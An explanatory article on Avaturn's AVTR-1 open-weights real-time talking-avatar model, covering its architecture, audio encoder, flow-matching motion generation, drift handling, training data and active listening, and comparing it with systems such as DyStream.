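# AVTR-1: Avaturn's open-weights model for real-time talking avatars

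## What Avaturn released and what a real-time avatar does

AVTR-1 is an AI model that animates a single portrait photo into a video of a person talking and listening. It works in real time, meaning that it generates video at least as fast as the video plays, so people can hold a live conversation with the avatar. Avaturn, legally named Goodsize Inc., released the model on 26 May 2026, according to the *Avaturn Live* page on Product Hunt, a site where companies announce new products. Avaturn Live's *Real-time AI avatars for live conversations* promotes the company's avatars for uses including customer support, sales training and education.

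The model takes a photo and two audio tracks, one with the avatar's speech and one with the user's. It outputs video at 25 frames a second, which Avaturn Live's *AVTR-1* model card describes as "lip-synced speech and active listening". The model generates this video in chunks of five frames, or 200 milliseconds, with one pass per chunk. It keeps producing chunks whether the avatar is speaking or silent, and it takes in the user's voice the whole time. Avaturn calls the model full duplex because it handles input and output at once, without waiting for turns.

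Sergei Sherman, Avaturn's chief executive, announced the model on Product Hunt, claiming that it "sets a new state of the art on key benchmarks" (*AVTR-1 Real-Time Open Weights Model*). *AVTR-1*, Avaturn's September 2026 technical report by Kravtsov, Ziganshin and colleagues, makes the narrower claim that the model had the best overall results among three systems built for two-sided conversation.

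The launch post uses both "open source" and "open weights", but "open weights" fits better. It means that anyone can download a model's parameters, the numbers produced by training, under terms the developer sets. Avaturn's licence allows free commercial use only for companies with less than $10 million in annual revenue, and open-source licences in the usual sense don't have this kind of restriction.

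### The face and the voice agent behind it

Most AI systems that hold spoken conversations are chains of separate models. Suppose a customer asks a shop's support agent where a parcel is. A speech recognition model turns the question into text, a large language model looks up the order and writes an answer, and a speech synthesis model reads the answer aloud. *Voice agent architecture* (Hall, 2026), a guide from the voice-infrastructure company LiveKit, puts the delay at two to four seconds if each stage waits for the previous one to finish. If the stages overlap, with speech synthesis starting before the full answer is written, the delay can drop below one second. Some newer models replace the chain with a single model that goes directly from audio to audio. In either design, the system also has to detect when the customer has finished talking, which is difficult because people pause in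 the middle of sentences.

An avatar goes at the end of this chain. LiveKit's *Bringing AI avatars to voice agents* describes a setup in which a plugin captures the agent's outgoing audio and forwards it to an avatar model on another machine. The avatar model then sends synchronized audio and video to the user, and it needs no information about parcels to do this.

AVTR-1 occupies the same position but also receives the user's voice. Kravtsov and colleagues leave interpreting the user's speech and producing the reply to an outside voice agent. Their software includes connectors for two such agents: OpenAI's Realtime API, which goes from audio to audio, and Cartesia Line, which runs the three-model chain. According to Cartesia's documentation, its agent handles the prompts, tools, voice and language model, while Avaturn handles the avatar session and rendering. LiveAvatar, a competing service,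 offers a similar split in its "LITE Mode", where the customer runs the conversation and the service only draws the face.

With AVTR-1 attached, the parcel question takes the following route:

1. The customer's microphone audio goes to two places at once, the voice agent and AVTR-1's listening track. The speech track holds silence. AVTR-1 generates a listening face.
2. The voice agent decides that the customer has finished, works out an answer and starts sending back speech in fragments of irregular length.
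3. Avaturn's streaming software cuts those fragments into 200-millisecond pieces and feeds them to the speech track. AVTR-1 generates five frames for each piece.
4. The streaming software pairs every frame with its 40 milliseconds of sound and sends both to the customer.
5. If the customer interrupts, the voice agent detects it and signals a stop. The streaming software throws away the speech that it has not yet committed to a chunk, and the face goes back to listening.

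So if the answer about the parcel is wrong, AVTR-1 will lip-sync the wrong answer. The voice agent produces the voice, chooses the words, decides when to reply and usually causes most of the delay. The model that moves the face receives only the audio of both voices, the portrait and the avatar's own recent movements. It gets no transcript or summary of the conversation.

This also means the product as a whole may not be "full duplex". The face runs continuously, but the voice agent behind it may well take strict turns. A user could then see the avatar react while they are still speaking, but wait a second or more for it to answer.

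### Three ways to make a live face

The oldest approach loops recorded video of a real person and uses a model to redraw the mouth to match new speech. *LLIA* (2025), a paper on low-latency avatars, describes early talking-head work as direct editing of an input video segment. Most of the picture looks right because it is real footage, and the model only has to draw a small area. But the head, eyes and brows still move as they did in the recording. *StreamAvatar* (2025) notes that methods of this kind often change only the mouth region and fail to produce natural head motion. Sherman wrote "We threw out the recording" in his launch post, which contrasts AVTR-1 with products that work this way.

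A second family animates a still portrait using a motion representation, a short list of numbers for each frame that describes head pose and expression separately from the person's appearance. One model predicts these numbers from audio, and another, the renderer, combines them with the portrait to draw the frame. The head's movement isn't tied to existing footage, so the avatar can turn, frown or smile at any moment. The model that predicts the movement also handles very little data per frame.

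The third family uses large video diffusion models, which start from random noise and refine it step by step into video. They generate the whole picture, including hair, shoulders and background, and some animate full bodies. *StreamAvatar* says this family has the best visual quality but that its standard form is unsuitable for live use, because the refinement takes many passes and uses later frames as well as earlier ones.

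AVTR-1 belongs to the second family. Its motion generator, which turns audio into movement, produces 42 numbers for each frame: three for the rotation of the head and 39 for the brow, eyes and mouth. That is far fewer than the nearly 800,000 values in a colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels.

AVTR-1 also starts from random noise. Its motion generator uses flow matching, a close relative of diffusion that trains a model to turn noise into a realistic sample in a few steps. *Live Avatar* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), which belongs to the third family, uses flow matching too, but it turns the noise into compressed video, while AVTR-1 turns it into a list of facial movements.

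*Live Avatar* needs more powerful hardware than AVTR-1. It has 14 billion parameters, and even after its developers cut the number of refinement steps, it reached only 5 frames a second on a single processor. Huang and colleagues got it to 45 frames a second, with 1.21 seconds before the first frame, by using five H100s, which are expensive data-centre chips, and having each one repeat a single refinement step. AVTR-1 runs in real time on some consumer graphics cards. Its motion generator has 153 million parameters and its audio encoder has roughly 300 million, so *Live Avatar* is about thirty times the size of those two parts together, not counting the networks that draw AVTR-1's picture.

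The second approach limits the face to movements that the numbers can express. *StreamAvatar* criticizes this whole family of methods for that limitation. AVTR-1 uses 42 numbers, which cover the head's rotation and the main features of the face but not hands, shoulders or hair.

Sherman says that AVTR-1 generates every pixel of the face. The renderer does draw the face afresh in each frame, by warping and decoding features it extracted from the photo. It then pastes the face region back into the full picture. No recorded video is involved, as the launch post says, but the area outside the face region comes from the original photo or a replacement background.

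### What is in the release

The published parts make a reasonable map of the pipeline. In the order in which the signal meets them, with the two programs that run everything at the end, they are:

- The audio encoder, a version of the speech model HuBERT that Avaturn fine-tuned, converts short windows of both audio tracks into numerical features that describe the speech.
- The motion generator takes those features, together with the avatar's recent movements and a description of the face in the portrait, and produces the motion representation for the next five frames.
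- The matting model, MODNet, separates the person from the background so that a different background can go behind them.
- The sample portraits and backgrounds let a developer run the system without supplying a photo.
- The inference code prepares the models for a particular graphics card and runs them, chunk after chunk.
- Avaturn Streamer, a separate program in the same code repository, connects the user, the voice agent and the model, and delivers sound and picture in step.

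The networks that draw the face are missing from this list because Avaturn did not make them. They come from LivePortrait, an open portrait-animation system from the Chinese company Kuaishou, and a developer who installs AVTR-1 gets them from the repository of another avatar project, Ditto. The face detector that locates the head in the photo comes from a third party as well. Avaturn's own contribution to the model is therefore mostly the motion generator and the adapted audio encoder. (The technical report uses "renderer" for the whole inference program, motion generator included, which can confuse anyone who reads it alongside other work in the field.)

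An outside build of AVTR-1 provides a rough check on the sizes Avaturn reports. *AVTR-1 pre-built TensorRT engines (RTX 40-series)*, a repository on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, contains the networks compiled for one generation of Nvidia cards and lists each file's size. The two motion-generator files total 300 megabytes. They store most numbers in two bytes each, which implies about 150 million parameters, close to the 153 million in the technical report. The audio encoder file is 608 megabytes, which implies about 304 million parameters. It accounts for more than half of the total file size, so the audio encoder is the largest part of AVTR-1 by this measure.

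Kravtsov and colleagues trained the motion generator on 926 hours of two-person conversation from an internal collection of videos, which Avaturn did not release. Other developers can run, inspect and modify AVTR-1, but they cannot retrain it on the same data.

### From body scans to talking faces

Goodsize started with 3D characters. Its phone app, *in3D*, turns a short video selfie into a 3D model of the user's body that games and design programs can import. The next product, Avaturn, made game characters from selfies, and Sherman wrote in a Product Hunt post that more than 20,000 developers had used it, including teams at Disney and Nike. These products have little in common technically with AVTR-1, because a game engine draws their characters from 3D geometry, while AVTR-1 draws a face from a photo. The company began moving towards live video before it launched its current service in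 2025. By January 2025, Avaturn's documentation described a "Text-to-Face API" for streaming avatars that speak text a developer supplies.

Avaturn launched Avaturn Live, its hosted service for conversations with avatars, on 13 November 2025. Sherman said it resulted from two years of research and criticized the rest of the market for settling for recorded animations with lip-sync, which he said users hate. A little over six months later, Avaturn released AVTR-1, which developers can run themselves.

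Sherman's main reason for opening the model was that generated video should have an open layer other companies can build on, as AI for text and then for live audio already did. When a commenter asked how AVTR-1 differed from the services of Tavus and HeyGen, two commercial rivals, the launch team said that developers can run it on their own machines for free and that outside contributions can speed up its development. Sherman also invited competitors to help build a public leaderboard for real-time avatars, which Avaturn chose not to launch alone. Avaturn has a commercial motive too, though the post does not dwell on it. Larger companies have to buy a licence, and developers who try the free version and don't want to run their own servers can pay for the hosted one.

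Early uptake was modest. The launch-day copy of Avaturn Live's *AVTR-1* model card listed 2 downloads, and by June the card listed 781 for the previous month. Downloads are a poor measure of use, since a downloaded copy may run thousands of conversations or never be used. The outside build for Nvidia graphics cards is better evidence that somebody got the system working, because its developer had to compile a missing component from source to make it run on Windows.

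Avaturn was still updating the model files in June, and the September technical report describes the released model in far more detail than the model card does. *Griffin*, from the competitor Tavus, reports that 48% of the people who talked to Tavus' new model on live video calls thought it was a real person. Kravtsov and colleagues report only automatic scores for AVTR-1, so there is no comparable figure for it.

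## How speech becomes facial motion

Turning speech into facial movement is hard for two reasons. People start shaping their lips for a sound before it is audible, so the audio so far isn't quite enough to determine their position. The same sentence can also go with many different nods, frowns and glances, so for most of the face there is no single correct movement to predict.

### The audio encoder

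Digital speech is a list of air-pressure measurements, in this case 16,000 per second. These are a poor guide to lip shape, because two people saying the same vowel produce very different measurements even though their lips move in much the same way. The encoder replaces the measurements with features that mostly reflect which sounds someone is making.

AVTR-1's encoder is a version of HuBERT, a speech model that learns from recordings without transcripts. Hsu, Bolte and colleagues (2021), in *HuBERT*, trained it roughly like this:

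1. A clustering program sorts short slices of the recordings into 100 groups, using simple measurements of their sound. Nobody names the groups or checks them. One might hold mostly "s" sounds, another mostly silence.
2. The network receives a recording with random 200-millisecond stretches blanked out, and it has to predict which group each missing slice belongs to.
3. Once the network is reasonably good at this, the clustering program sorts the slices again, this time into 500 groups and by the network's own internal features. A fresh round of training uses these better labels.

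To fill a gap, the network has to identify the surrounding sounds and work out which sounds tend to come between them. Many of the group labels are wrong, but Hsu and colleagues argue that consistency matters more than correctness, since a network can still learn a lot from labels that are wrong in the same way every time.

AVTR-1 uses the 24-layer "Large" version, which was trained on 60,000 hours of English audiobooks. This version outputs a set of 1,024 numbers for every 20 milliseconds of audio. A video frame lasts 40 milliseconds, so for each track, AVTR-1 averages the two sets that cover a frame into one.

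*DyStream* (Chen and Liu, 2025) offers some evidence that this kind of pretraining helps with lip movement. It describes a similar system, which also uses a motion representation and flow matching to generate a talking and listening face from a portrait and two voices. That system produces one frame at a time where AVTR-1 produces five, and Avaturn doesn't list it among AVTR-1's sources. Chen and Liu compared speech encoders by Sync-C, an automatic score for how well lip movement matches sound (higher is better). Two pretrained encoders, wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, scored 8.1 and 8.0. When wav2vec 2.0 started from random numbers instead of being pretrained, its score fell to 4.6. Pretraining therefore made much more difference than the choice between these two encoders.

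The same experiment suggests that AVTR-1 may lose some lip accuracy because of how it was trained. When Chen and Liu froze DyStream's encoder, so that training on faces could no longer adjust it, Sync-C fell from 8.1 to 6.0. Kravtsov and colleagues similarly ran the original HuBERT once over all their recordings, stored the features and trained the motion generator on them. This saves a lot of computing, but it prevents training on lip motion from adjusting the encoder. AVTR-1 may lose less accuracy than DyStream did, since its motion generator has its own layers for reprocessing the audio features. Kravtsov and colleagues don't report a comparison with a version of AVTR-1 whose encoder was trained on faces.

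### Short windows and lookahead

Avaturn did fine-tune HuBERT, but for a different purpose. HuBERT's features for each moment depend on the whole recording, including later audio that doesn't exist yet in a live conversation. Kravtsov and colleagues found that when the original encoder gets only the 200 milliseconds that the model is about to animate, its features differ by 30–60% from the ones it computes with the full recording. To avoid most of that loss, the encoder needed about two seconds of earlier audio and at least 400 milliseconds of later audio, which was too long to wait.

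They addressed this with self-distillation, training one copy of HuBERT to reproduce the features of another. The frozen copy processed full recordings, while the copy being trained received only 525 milliseconds of audio: 120 from before the current chunk, 200 from the chunk itself and 205 from after it. The error dropped from about 50% to 12%.

They also replaced a tenth of the training windows with silence or faint noise. This matters more for an avatar than for most speech software, because its speech track is silent whenever the user is talking. Avaturn still warns in its model card that heavy background noise in the audio can cause motion artifacts. The risk is mainly to the listening track, because a user's surroundings are often noisy, while a speech synthesizer's output is clean.

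The motion generator uses more than this half second of audio because the software keeps the features from earlier chunks. Each new chunk of motion draws on three seconds of past audio from each voice, plus the current 200 milliseconds and the next 200. The software doesn't keep the features for those last 200 milliseconds. The encoder computes them again on the next pass, when that audio is current and the encoder also has some of the audio that follows it.

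Lookahead is the audio that comes after the frame being drawn. A talking face needs it because the lips prepare for a sound before making it, which is called anticipatory coarticulation. For example, the lips are already round during the "t" of "two", but not during the "t" of "tea", so a model that has received only the "t" can't tell which lip shape is right. The obvious solution for a live model is to wait for a little more audio before drawing the frame, which adds some delay.

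Chen and Liu measured how much that waiting helps. In the standard wav2vec 2.0, one layer alone uses audio from up to 1.28 seconds ahead. They rebuilt the model so they could control exactly how far ahead it reached, then trained versions with different limits.

| Later audio available | Sync-C |
|---|---|
| None | 3.0 |
| 20 ms | 6.0 |
| 40 ms | 6.9 |
| 60 ms | 7.4 |
| 80 ms | 7.7 |
| Whole recording | 8.1 |

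The first 20 milliseconds account for more than half of the total gain, and the first 80 account for about nine tenths. Real footage scored 7.6 in the same paper, slightly below the 80-millisecond version, so small differences near the bottom of the table may not mean much.

Chen and Liu chose 60 milliseconds of future audio because it adds no delay. OpenAI's Realtime API delivers speech in 100-millisecond packets, and one frame uses 40 milliseconds, so the other 60 have already arrived. They call a small amount of future audio essential for modelling speech properly. The score of 3.0 makes it look slightly more important than it is, though. Mimi, an encoder designed to run without later audio, scored 5.6 in the same comparison, so part of the low score comes from a weak encoder rather than the missing future audio.

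AVTR-1 has much more lookahead than DyStream. The last frame of a chunk has 205 milliseconds of later audio available, and the first frame has 365 because the audio for the other four frames is also available. If Chen and Liu's curve holds for AVTR-1, even more lookahead would hardly improve its lip motion.

### From dance and gesture to faces

The motion generator derives from models outside the talking-head field. According to Avaturn's model card, the company built its first prototype from S2G-MDDiffusion, which generates hand and arm gestures from speech and itself builds on EDGE, a model that generates dance from music. The released model has since "diverged substantially" from S2G-MDDiffusion, according to the card, which doesn't list the parts that remain. Comparing the papers gives a fair idea of what each model contributed.

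*EDGE* (Tseng, Castellon and Liu, 2022) represents a dancer as 151 numbers per frame, mostly joint rotations. The pretrained music model Jukebox turns a song into features, and a transformer (the type of network behind large language models) uses those features to turn random noise into five seconds of dance. AVTR-1 follows the same outline, but it uses HuBERT instead of Jukebox and generates the motion of a face instead of a dancer.

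S2G-MDDiffusion, introduced in *Co-Speech Gesture Video Generation via Motion-Decoupled Diffusion Model* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024), extended this from music to speech and from skeletons to video of real people. It represents each frame by a small set of points on the body, generates the movement of those points from speech, and then warps a photo of the speaker to follow them. AVTR-1 also separates movement from appearance, but its motion representation comes from LivePortrait.

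Both older models use diffusion to generate several seconds of movement at once, so they need several seconds of audio before they can start, which makes them unsuitable for conversation. Avaturn mainly shortened the output to five frames and changed how the model turns noise into movement.

### Flow matching

The motion generator takes in the features of both voices, the last 75 frames of movement and the description of the portrait. The network processes each input on its own path and adds up the results. Kravtsov and colleagues kept the paths separate so that the audio would not compete with the other inputs for the network's attention. They also added a small gate that estimates who is speaking and weights the two voices accordingly, because the software that separated the voices in their training recordings left traces of each voice on the other's track.

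A simpler network could predict the movement directly, but it would tend to average the possible movements. If people sometimes tilt their heads left on a certain phrase and sometimes right, a direct predictor makes the smallest error by putting the head in the middle, where it barely moves. He and colleagues report that early gesture models tended to produce averaged gestures like this. Starting from random noise avoids the problem because different noise can lead to different movements, each of which can be plausible.

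*Flow Matching Guide and Code* (2024) describes the method as learning a velocity field. This is a rule that gives, for any point on the way from noise to real data, the direction and speed in which to move. To make a training example, AVTR-1's developers took some recorded movement m and some random noise ε and mixed them:

m_t = (1 − t) ε + t m

At t = 0 the mixture is pure noise, ε, and at t = 1 it is the recorded movement, m, so getting from one to the other in one unit of time takes a velocity of m − ε. The network receives the mixture, the value of t and the other inputs, and learns to predict that velocity. Chen and Liu describe the same line by its share of noise, σ, and write it as m_t = (1 − σ) m_0 + σ ε, where m_0 is the recorded movement. Their network predicts m_0, and the velocity is calculated from it.

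To see how generation works, take a single one of the 42 numbers, say one that tracks the lower lip. AVTR-1 rescales all of them so that 0 is the average in the training data and 1 is one standard deviation above it. Suppose the noise starts this number at 1.0 and the network's prediction points to a clean value of 0.2. The velocity is 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8. AVTR-1 takes four equal steps, so each step changes the number by −0.2:

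1.0 → 0.8 → 0.6 → 0.4 → 0.2

DyStream takes five steps, so each one would change it by −0.16:

1.0 → 0.84 → 0.68 → 0.52 → 0.36 → 0.20

The network makes a new prediction at every step, and the prediction shifts as the noise clears. If it stayed the same, a single big step would work just as well. At the start the chunk is pure noise, so the network's best guess is a blend of all the movements that would suit the audio. After one step, the chunk's 210 numbers (five frames of 42) begin to show which movement is emerging, and the network might now predict a final value of 0.3 instead of 0.2. Three quarters of the way remains, so the new velocity is (0.3 − 0.8) / 0.75, or about −0.67, and the second step lands on 0.63 instead of 0.6.

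Few steps are needed, at least for the lips. Chen and Liu got a Sync-C of 7.17 with one step, 7.37 with five and 7.39 with ten. They also tried replacing flow matching with direct prediction of the movement. Lip-sync fell only slightly, from 8.1 to 7.9, while the listening face became less varied, by about 7% for head movement and 11% for expression. It makes sense that listening loses more, because speech nearly determines how the mouth moves, while a listener may or may not nod. These differences are modest, though, and in DyStream at least, the averaging problem looks milder than the theory would suggest.

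AVTR-1 correlates the noise for each frame with the noise for the previous one, including across the border between chunks. Completely independent noise would push neighbouring frames towards different movements, and the face would jitter. The software also keeps every noise value between −1.2 and 1.2, because Kravtsov and colleagues found in their examples that extreme noise produced extreme faces.

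To reduce jitter, the training objective penalizes abrupt changes in position, speed and acceleration, and includes the last three frames of the previous chunk in the calculation. It also scores head rotation, brow, eyes and mouth separately and weights them equally, so that a region described by many numbers doesn't count for more than one described by few.

### Guidance

A network that has learned to use several inputs may still follow one of them too weakly. Lips may move at roughly the right times but not open far enough. Classifier-free guidance is a standard remedy. Tseng and colleagues give the usual formula, which in simplified notation is:

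guided prediction = w × (prediction with the input) + (1 − w) × (prediction without it)

When w = 1, the result is the ordinary prediction. A larger w exaggerates the difference the input makes. For example, if the network predicts a mouth opening of 0.1 without the audio and 0.5 with it, w = 1.5 gives 1.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.7. The network has to be able to predict without the input, so its developers withhold the input from some training examples.

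In EDGE, human raters preferred dances generated with a guidance weight of 2 over those with a weight of 1 in 58% of comparisons, but the dances with the higher weight were less varied on both of the paper's diversity measures.

AVTR-1 has three inputs to strengthen, so its formula has three parts. It starts from a prediction based on past movement alone and adds the difference that each input makes:

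guided = past + w₁ (past and speech track − past) + w₂ (past and listening track − past) + w₃ (past and portrait − past)

Each name stands for the network's prediction from those inputs. The calculation happens on an intermediate layer, just before the network computes its final output. Each chunk takes sixteen predictions, four at each of four steps, and the software computes each group of four together. Unlike Chen and Liu's version, AVTR-1's does not include a prediction from all the inputs at once, so it adds up the separate effects of the two voices and the portrait.

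The method allows different weights for rotation, brow, eyes and mouth, so a developer could in principle strengthen the effect of speech on the lips without changing its effect on head rotation. The released software takes only one weight per input. In the third-party build on Hugging Face, these weights are inputs to the compiled network, so developers can change them between requests without rebuilding anything. It's less clear which weights they should choose. In DyStream, lip-sync was usually best when the two weights that involve the avatar's speech added up to about 1.5. Kravtsov and colleagues don't report a similar search for AVTR-1, and DyStream's number doesn't apply to it because the formulas differ.

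The file sizes in the same build also suggest that roughly 10 million of the motion generator's parameters prepare the inputs and roughly 140 million make the guided predictions. The larger part runs four times per chunk, while HuBERT, the bigger network, runs once for both tracks together.

### Long conversations and drift

When the model finishes a chunk, it adds the five new frames to the movement history, drops the oldest five, and begins the next chunk. This is called autoregressive generation because the model continues from its own earlier output. The model can keep generating for as long as the conversation lasts, and every chunk takes the same amount of computation.

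AVTR-1 uses a long history of 75 frames because a single frame shows where something is but not which way it is moving. He et al. first tried to join their gesture segments by passing only the last frame of one segment to the next, and the result flickered and jittered at the joins. They worked around this by generating several candidates for each new segment and keeping the one that fitted best. AVTR-1 doesn't need to generate several candidates because its history already contains the direction and speed of everything on the face.

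Because the model continues from its own output, its mistakes become part of its next input. If the head ends a chunk slightly too far to the left, the next chunk starts from there. *Livatar-1* (2025), a report on another real-time talking-head system, names this drift and inaccurate lip-sync as the two key problems in the field.

Ordinary training makes drift worse because the network only ever continues from recorded, correct movement and doesn't learn to continue from movement that is slightly wrong. Kravtsov and colleagues therefore trained theirs on sequences of five chunks, or one second of video, and after the first pass through the data began to replace the recorded history with the network's own estimates. They started with the last chunk of each sequence and moved one chunk earlier with every pass. They also labelled each piece of history with the amount of noise in the input the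 network had estimated it from, so that the network could distinguish recordings from rough estimates. The training sequences are still much shorter than conversations, which last minutes.

DyStream's answer to drift is an anchor frame, a reference pose that the network receives every time no matter where the head has gone since. In use, the anchor is always the original portrait. In training, Chen and Liu picked it at random from the last ten frames of each sequence. They generated ten videos of three minutes each and measured how far the head had turned from its starting position, on average:

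| Anchor in training | First 10 s | First 60 s | Full 180 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the last ten frames | 6.6° | 7.7° | 7.6° |
| From anywhere in the sequence | 11.7° | 12.7° | 12.9° |
| None | 30.1° | 34.0° | 34.5° |

A few degrees are normal because people move their heads. The bottom row is odd because, without an anchor, nearly all the drift happens in the first ten seconds and then levels off, instead of building up slowly. The head seems to swing quickly to another position and stay near it. The anchor prevents most of this. It probably works best when it comes from the end of the training sequence because the network is generating that part, so it learns to keep new frames close to the anchor.

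AVTR-1 describes the portrait with 129 numbers for head rotation, face shape and expression, which accompany every chunk. In training, these numbers were the median values for the person in the recording, but in use they come from the photo. The model therefore uses the pose in the photo as the person's usual pose. If the portrait shows a tilted head or a broad grin, the avatar may keep returning to it. The third guidance weight controls how strong this tendency is.

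It is not yet known whether this holds the head steady over a long call. Kravtsov and colleagues don't report a test like Chen and Liu's, and Avaturn warns in its model card of "subtle motion artifacts during long monologues".

Chen and Liu also argue against working in chunks at all, because a model has to wait for a whole chunk of audio before it can start. Shortening the chunks made lip-sync worse in their experiments. They reproduced an older system called INFP, which normally generates 32 frames at once, and reduced the number of new frames per pass. Sync-C dropped from 6.9 to 5.3 at four frames and to 1.7 at one frame. AVTR-1 uses five-frame chunks, yet it came close to DyStream on lip-sync in Avaturn's own tests. The reason is probably lookahead, as short chunks seem to work if the model also gets the audio that follows them. AVTR-1 gets 205 milliseconds of audio beyond each chunk,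 whereas in the shortened INFP the new frames sat at the very end of the window, so the last of them had no later audio.

### Training data and languages

Avaturn's model card describes the training data as "publicly available video content" of people in conversations and presentations, while its technical report describes an internal collection of conversations only. Both can be true if the company gathered public videos and kept only the conversations. Neither document names the sources or lists the languages in the recordings.

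Kravtsov and colleagues selected the training data from 34,219 videos. Human annotators kept 1,472 of them, about 1,370 hours, each with at least one stretch in which exactly two people talk to each other with both faces clearly visible. Automatic checks then removed scenes where the software couldn't follow both faces and stretches with implausible movement, leaving 926 hours. The two voices were usually mixed on one soundtrack, so the team separated them with a program that matches each voice to the moving lips. Either person could then serve as the avatar. The training program picked one at random and used the other's voice as the listening track.

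Training the motion generator on this data took about 35 hours on a single Nvidia GH200, a data-centre processor, which is cheap by current standards. Anyone who wants to train a rival version will have more trouble getting the 926 hours of clean two-person video than the computing power.

The documentation is weakest on language coverage. HuBERT was trained on English audiobooks, and Avaturn used more English audiobooks, along with the conversation videos, to train it to work with short windows. The model card warns of "less accurate lip synchronization on phoneme inventories that are under-represented in training" (a phoneme inventory is the set of sounds a language uses). The card doesn't list the supported languages, and a user has asked about them on Avaturn Live's Hugging Face page.

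AVTR-1 will move its lips to speech in any language, because it works from sound rather than text. Many sounds are common to most languages, but the avatar may form the wrong lip shapes for sounds that English lacks. The vowel in French "tu", for example, combines the tongue position of "ee" with rounded lips. An encoder trained on little French might give it features close to those of "ee", and the avatar would then spread its lips instead of rounding them. Avaturn hasn't published lip-sync scores by language, so a company that wants an avatar for Thai or Turkish customers will have to test it with people who speak the language.

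## How the avatar reacts while the user speaks

People usually nod, smile, raise their eyebrows or glance away while someone talks to them, and the speaker takes these movements as signs of attention. Avatar developers call this active listening. A co-founder of Avaturn named it on Product Hunt as her favourite feature of the company's hosted service, describing avatars "smiling, nodding and reacting to what you are saying".

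AVTR-1 produces these reactions with the same motion generator that moves the lips. The generator runs continuously, so a nod can start at any point in the user's sentence. The head can turn and tilt, but its size and position come from the photo, so the avatar never leans in. It can't murmur "mm-hm" on its own, because all its sound comes from the voice agent.

Simpler avatars play an idle loop until their next reply, repeating a short clip of the face blinking and shifting slightly. The blinks and nods come at the same points in the clip whatever the user says.

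Other systems also generate a listening face but treat listening as a separate mode. Chen and Liu describe one, ViCo-X, that uses a component to switch between separate speaking and listening generators, often with unnatural transitions. Another, DIM, uses a single model but still needs someone to assign the role by hand. AVTR-1 weights the two voices continuously instead of switching between modes. The last three seconds of movement carry over when the avatar begins to talk, so a smile can continue into the reply. If the user laughs while the avatar is speaking, the generator receives the laugh too.

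### Why listening is harder to learn than lip movement

*Avatar Forcing* (Ki, Jang and colleagues, 2026) describes lip-sync as almost a one-to-one match with the sound, whereas a reaction has no single correct form. If someone says "I finally quit my job yesterday", one friend might smile, another might raise her eyebrows and a third might wait to find out why.

This causes trouble in training, where the only reference is what one particular listener did. Suppose the recorded listener nodded on "quit" and the network predicts the same nod half a second later. A frame-by-frame comparison counts two mistakes, a missing nod and an extra one. Predicting no nod would count as only one mistake, so a network that minimizes this error learns to keep the head still. Flow matching is meant to reduce this averaging problem.

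The people in the recordings also often sit still. Ki and colleagues found that in ViCo, a collection of conversation videos, listeners' expressions varied less than speakers' did. A model that copies such listeners accurately will be rather passive. AVTR-1 is even more passive than the people it imitates, at least in its head movements. In tests by Kravtsov and colleagues, the variance of its head pose while listening was about half that of the recorded listeners.

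### DyStream's listening test

Chen and Liu tested how DyStream reacts while listening, using 38 clips from RealTalk, another collection of conversation videos. The clips last 3 to 14 seconds each, less than nine minutes in total. They compared DyStream with their own reproduction of INFP, the older system that generates movement in long chunks.

A face-tracking program measured expression and head pose in every video. From these measurements, Chen and Liu calculated the Fréchet distance between the distributions of movements in the generated videos and the real recordings (lower is closer), and the variance, which is higher when the face moves more.

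| System | Expression distance | Head pose distance | Expression variance | Head pose variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INFP, reproduced | 0.141 | 3.158 | 0.185 | 0.200 |
| DyStream | 0.074 | 3.192 | 0.275 | 0.596 |
| DyStream without flow matching | 0.079 | 3.236 | 0.246 | 0.556 |
| DyStream with 80 ms of later audio | 0.069 | 3.489 | 0.263 | 0.338 |

DyStream's expression distance is about half of INFP's, and the two are roughly equal on head pose. The main DyStream result comes from an offline version whose encoder had the whole recording, so the bottom row is closer to what a user would see on a live call.

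Removing flow matching slightly reduced the variety in the face but hardly changed either distance. It also lowered the frame-by-frame error in head pose from 1.636 to 1.472, as expected if the network's output had moved towards the average.

These measures don't account for when a movement happens, which is a serious gap. A listener who nods at random could get an excellent Fréchet distance as long as the nods looked natural. Higher variance also isn't always better. In Ki and colleagues' own tests on RealTalk, a generator that received nothing from the user had a variance of 2.78, against 1.66 for the real people. So Chen and Liu's test is decent evidence that DyStream's listening face looks more natural than the reproduced INFP's, but not that the face is responding to anyone.

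### The objection to two audio tracks

Zhang, Shen and Li (2026) argue in *EmbodiedHead* that giving an avatar two audio tracks is a mistake for live conversation. Earlier two-track systems generate a long stretch of movement at once and need both voices for that whole stretch. To draw a listening face for the next three seconds, such a system would need the user's audio for those three seconds, which is available in a recording but not in a live call. Without it, Zhang and colleagues argue, these systems tend to follow one voice at a time anyway.

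The EmbodiedHead system therefore uses a single audio stream and labels every frame as speaking or listening. If the voice agent has speech waiting, the software puts that speech in the stream and labels the frames "speaking". Otherwise it uses the microphone audio and labels them "listening". Without the labels, a network with only one stream might move the avatar's lips to the user's words.

The drawback is that the stream leaves out the user's voice while the agent speaks, so an avatar built this way can't react to a laugh or an "oh really?" during its own turn. AVTR-1 always receives both tracks, which at least gives it the information it would need to react.

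The objection applies to systems that need a long window. Ki and colleagues measured a delay of 3.4 seconds in their reproduction of INFP. But developers of a two-track system can limit the encoder for the user's voice to audio that has already arrived, as Chen and Liu did in the live version of DyStream. They reasoned that people take about 300 milliseconds to react in conversation, and that a listener, unlike a speaker, doesn't have to shape the lips before a sound. Expression distance was no worse in the live version (0.069 against 0.074). Head pose variance fell by 43%, but that version also had less of the avatar's own audio to work with, so it's hard to say which change was responsible.

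AVTR-1's listening track has the same lookahead as its speech track, so it isn't limited to past audio. The streaming software gets this "future" audio by waiting for it to arrive, which makes the avatar react more slowly.

Kravtsov and colleagues timed the avatar's spoken replies and its response to interruptions but not its facial reactions, and nobody else has published a measurement of those. Their scheduling rules allow a rough estimate. The software takes 200 milliseconds to collect a chunk of the user's voice, holds it for another 200 as lookahead, and starts drawing 100 milliseconds before the frames are due, so the face runs about half a second behind the voice. The generator probably doesn't reduce this delay much by reacting to the lookahead, because it learned from people who could only react to sounds they had already heard. Adding 300 milliseconds for a human-like reaction and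 about 200 for the network and audio processing brings the total to around one second.

Sherman promised a faster reaction in his launch post on Product Hunt: "The brow lifts at word three because you sounded surprised at word three". At an ordinary 150 words a minute, a one-second delay would move the lift to word five or six. That is still well before the end of a long sentence, which is the comparison Sherman was making.

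### Tone and meaning

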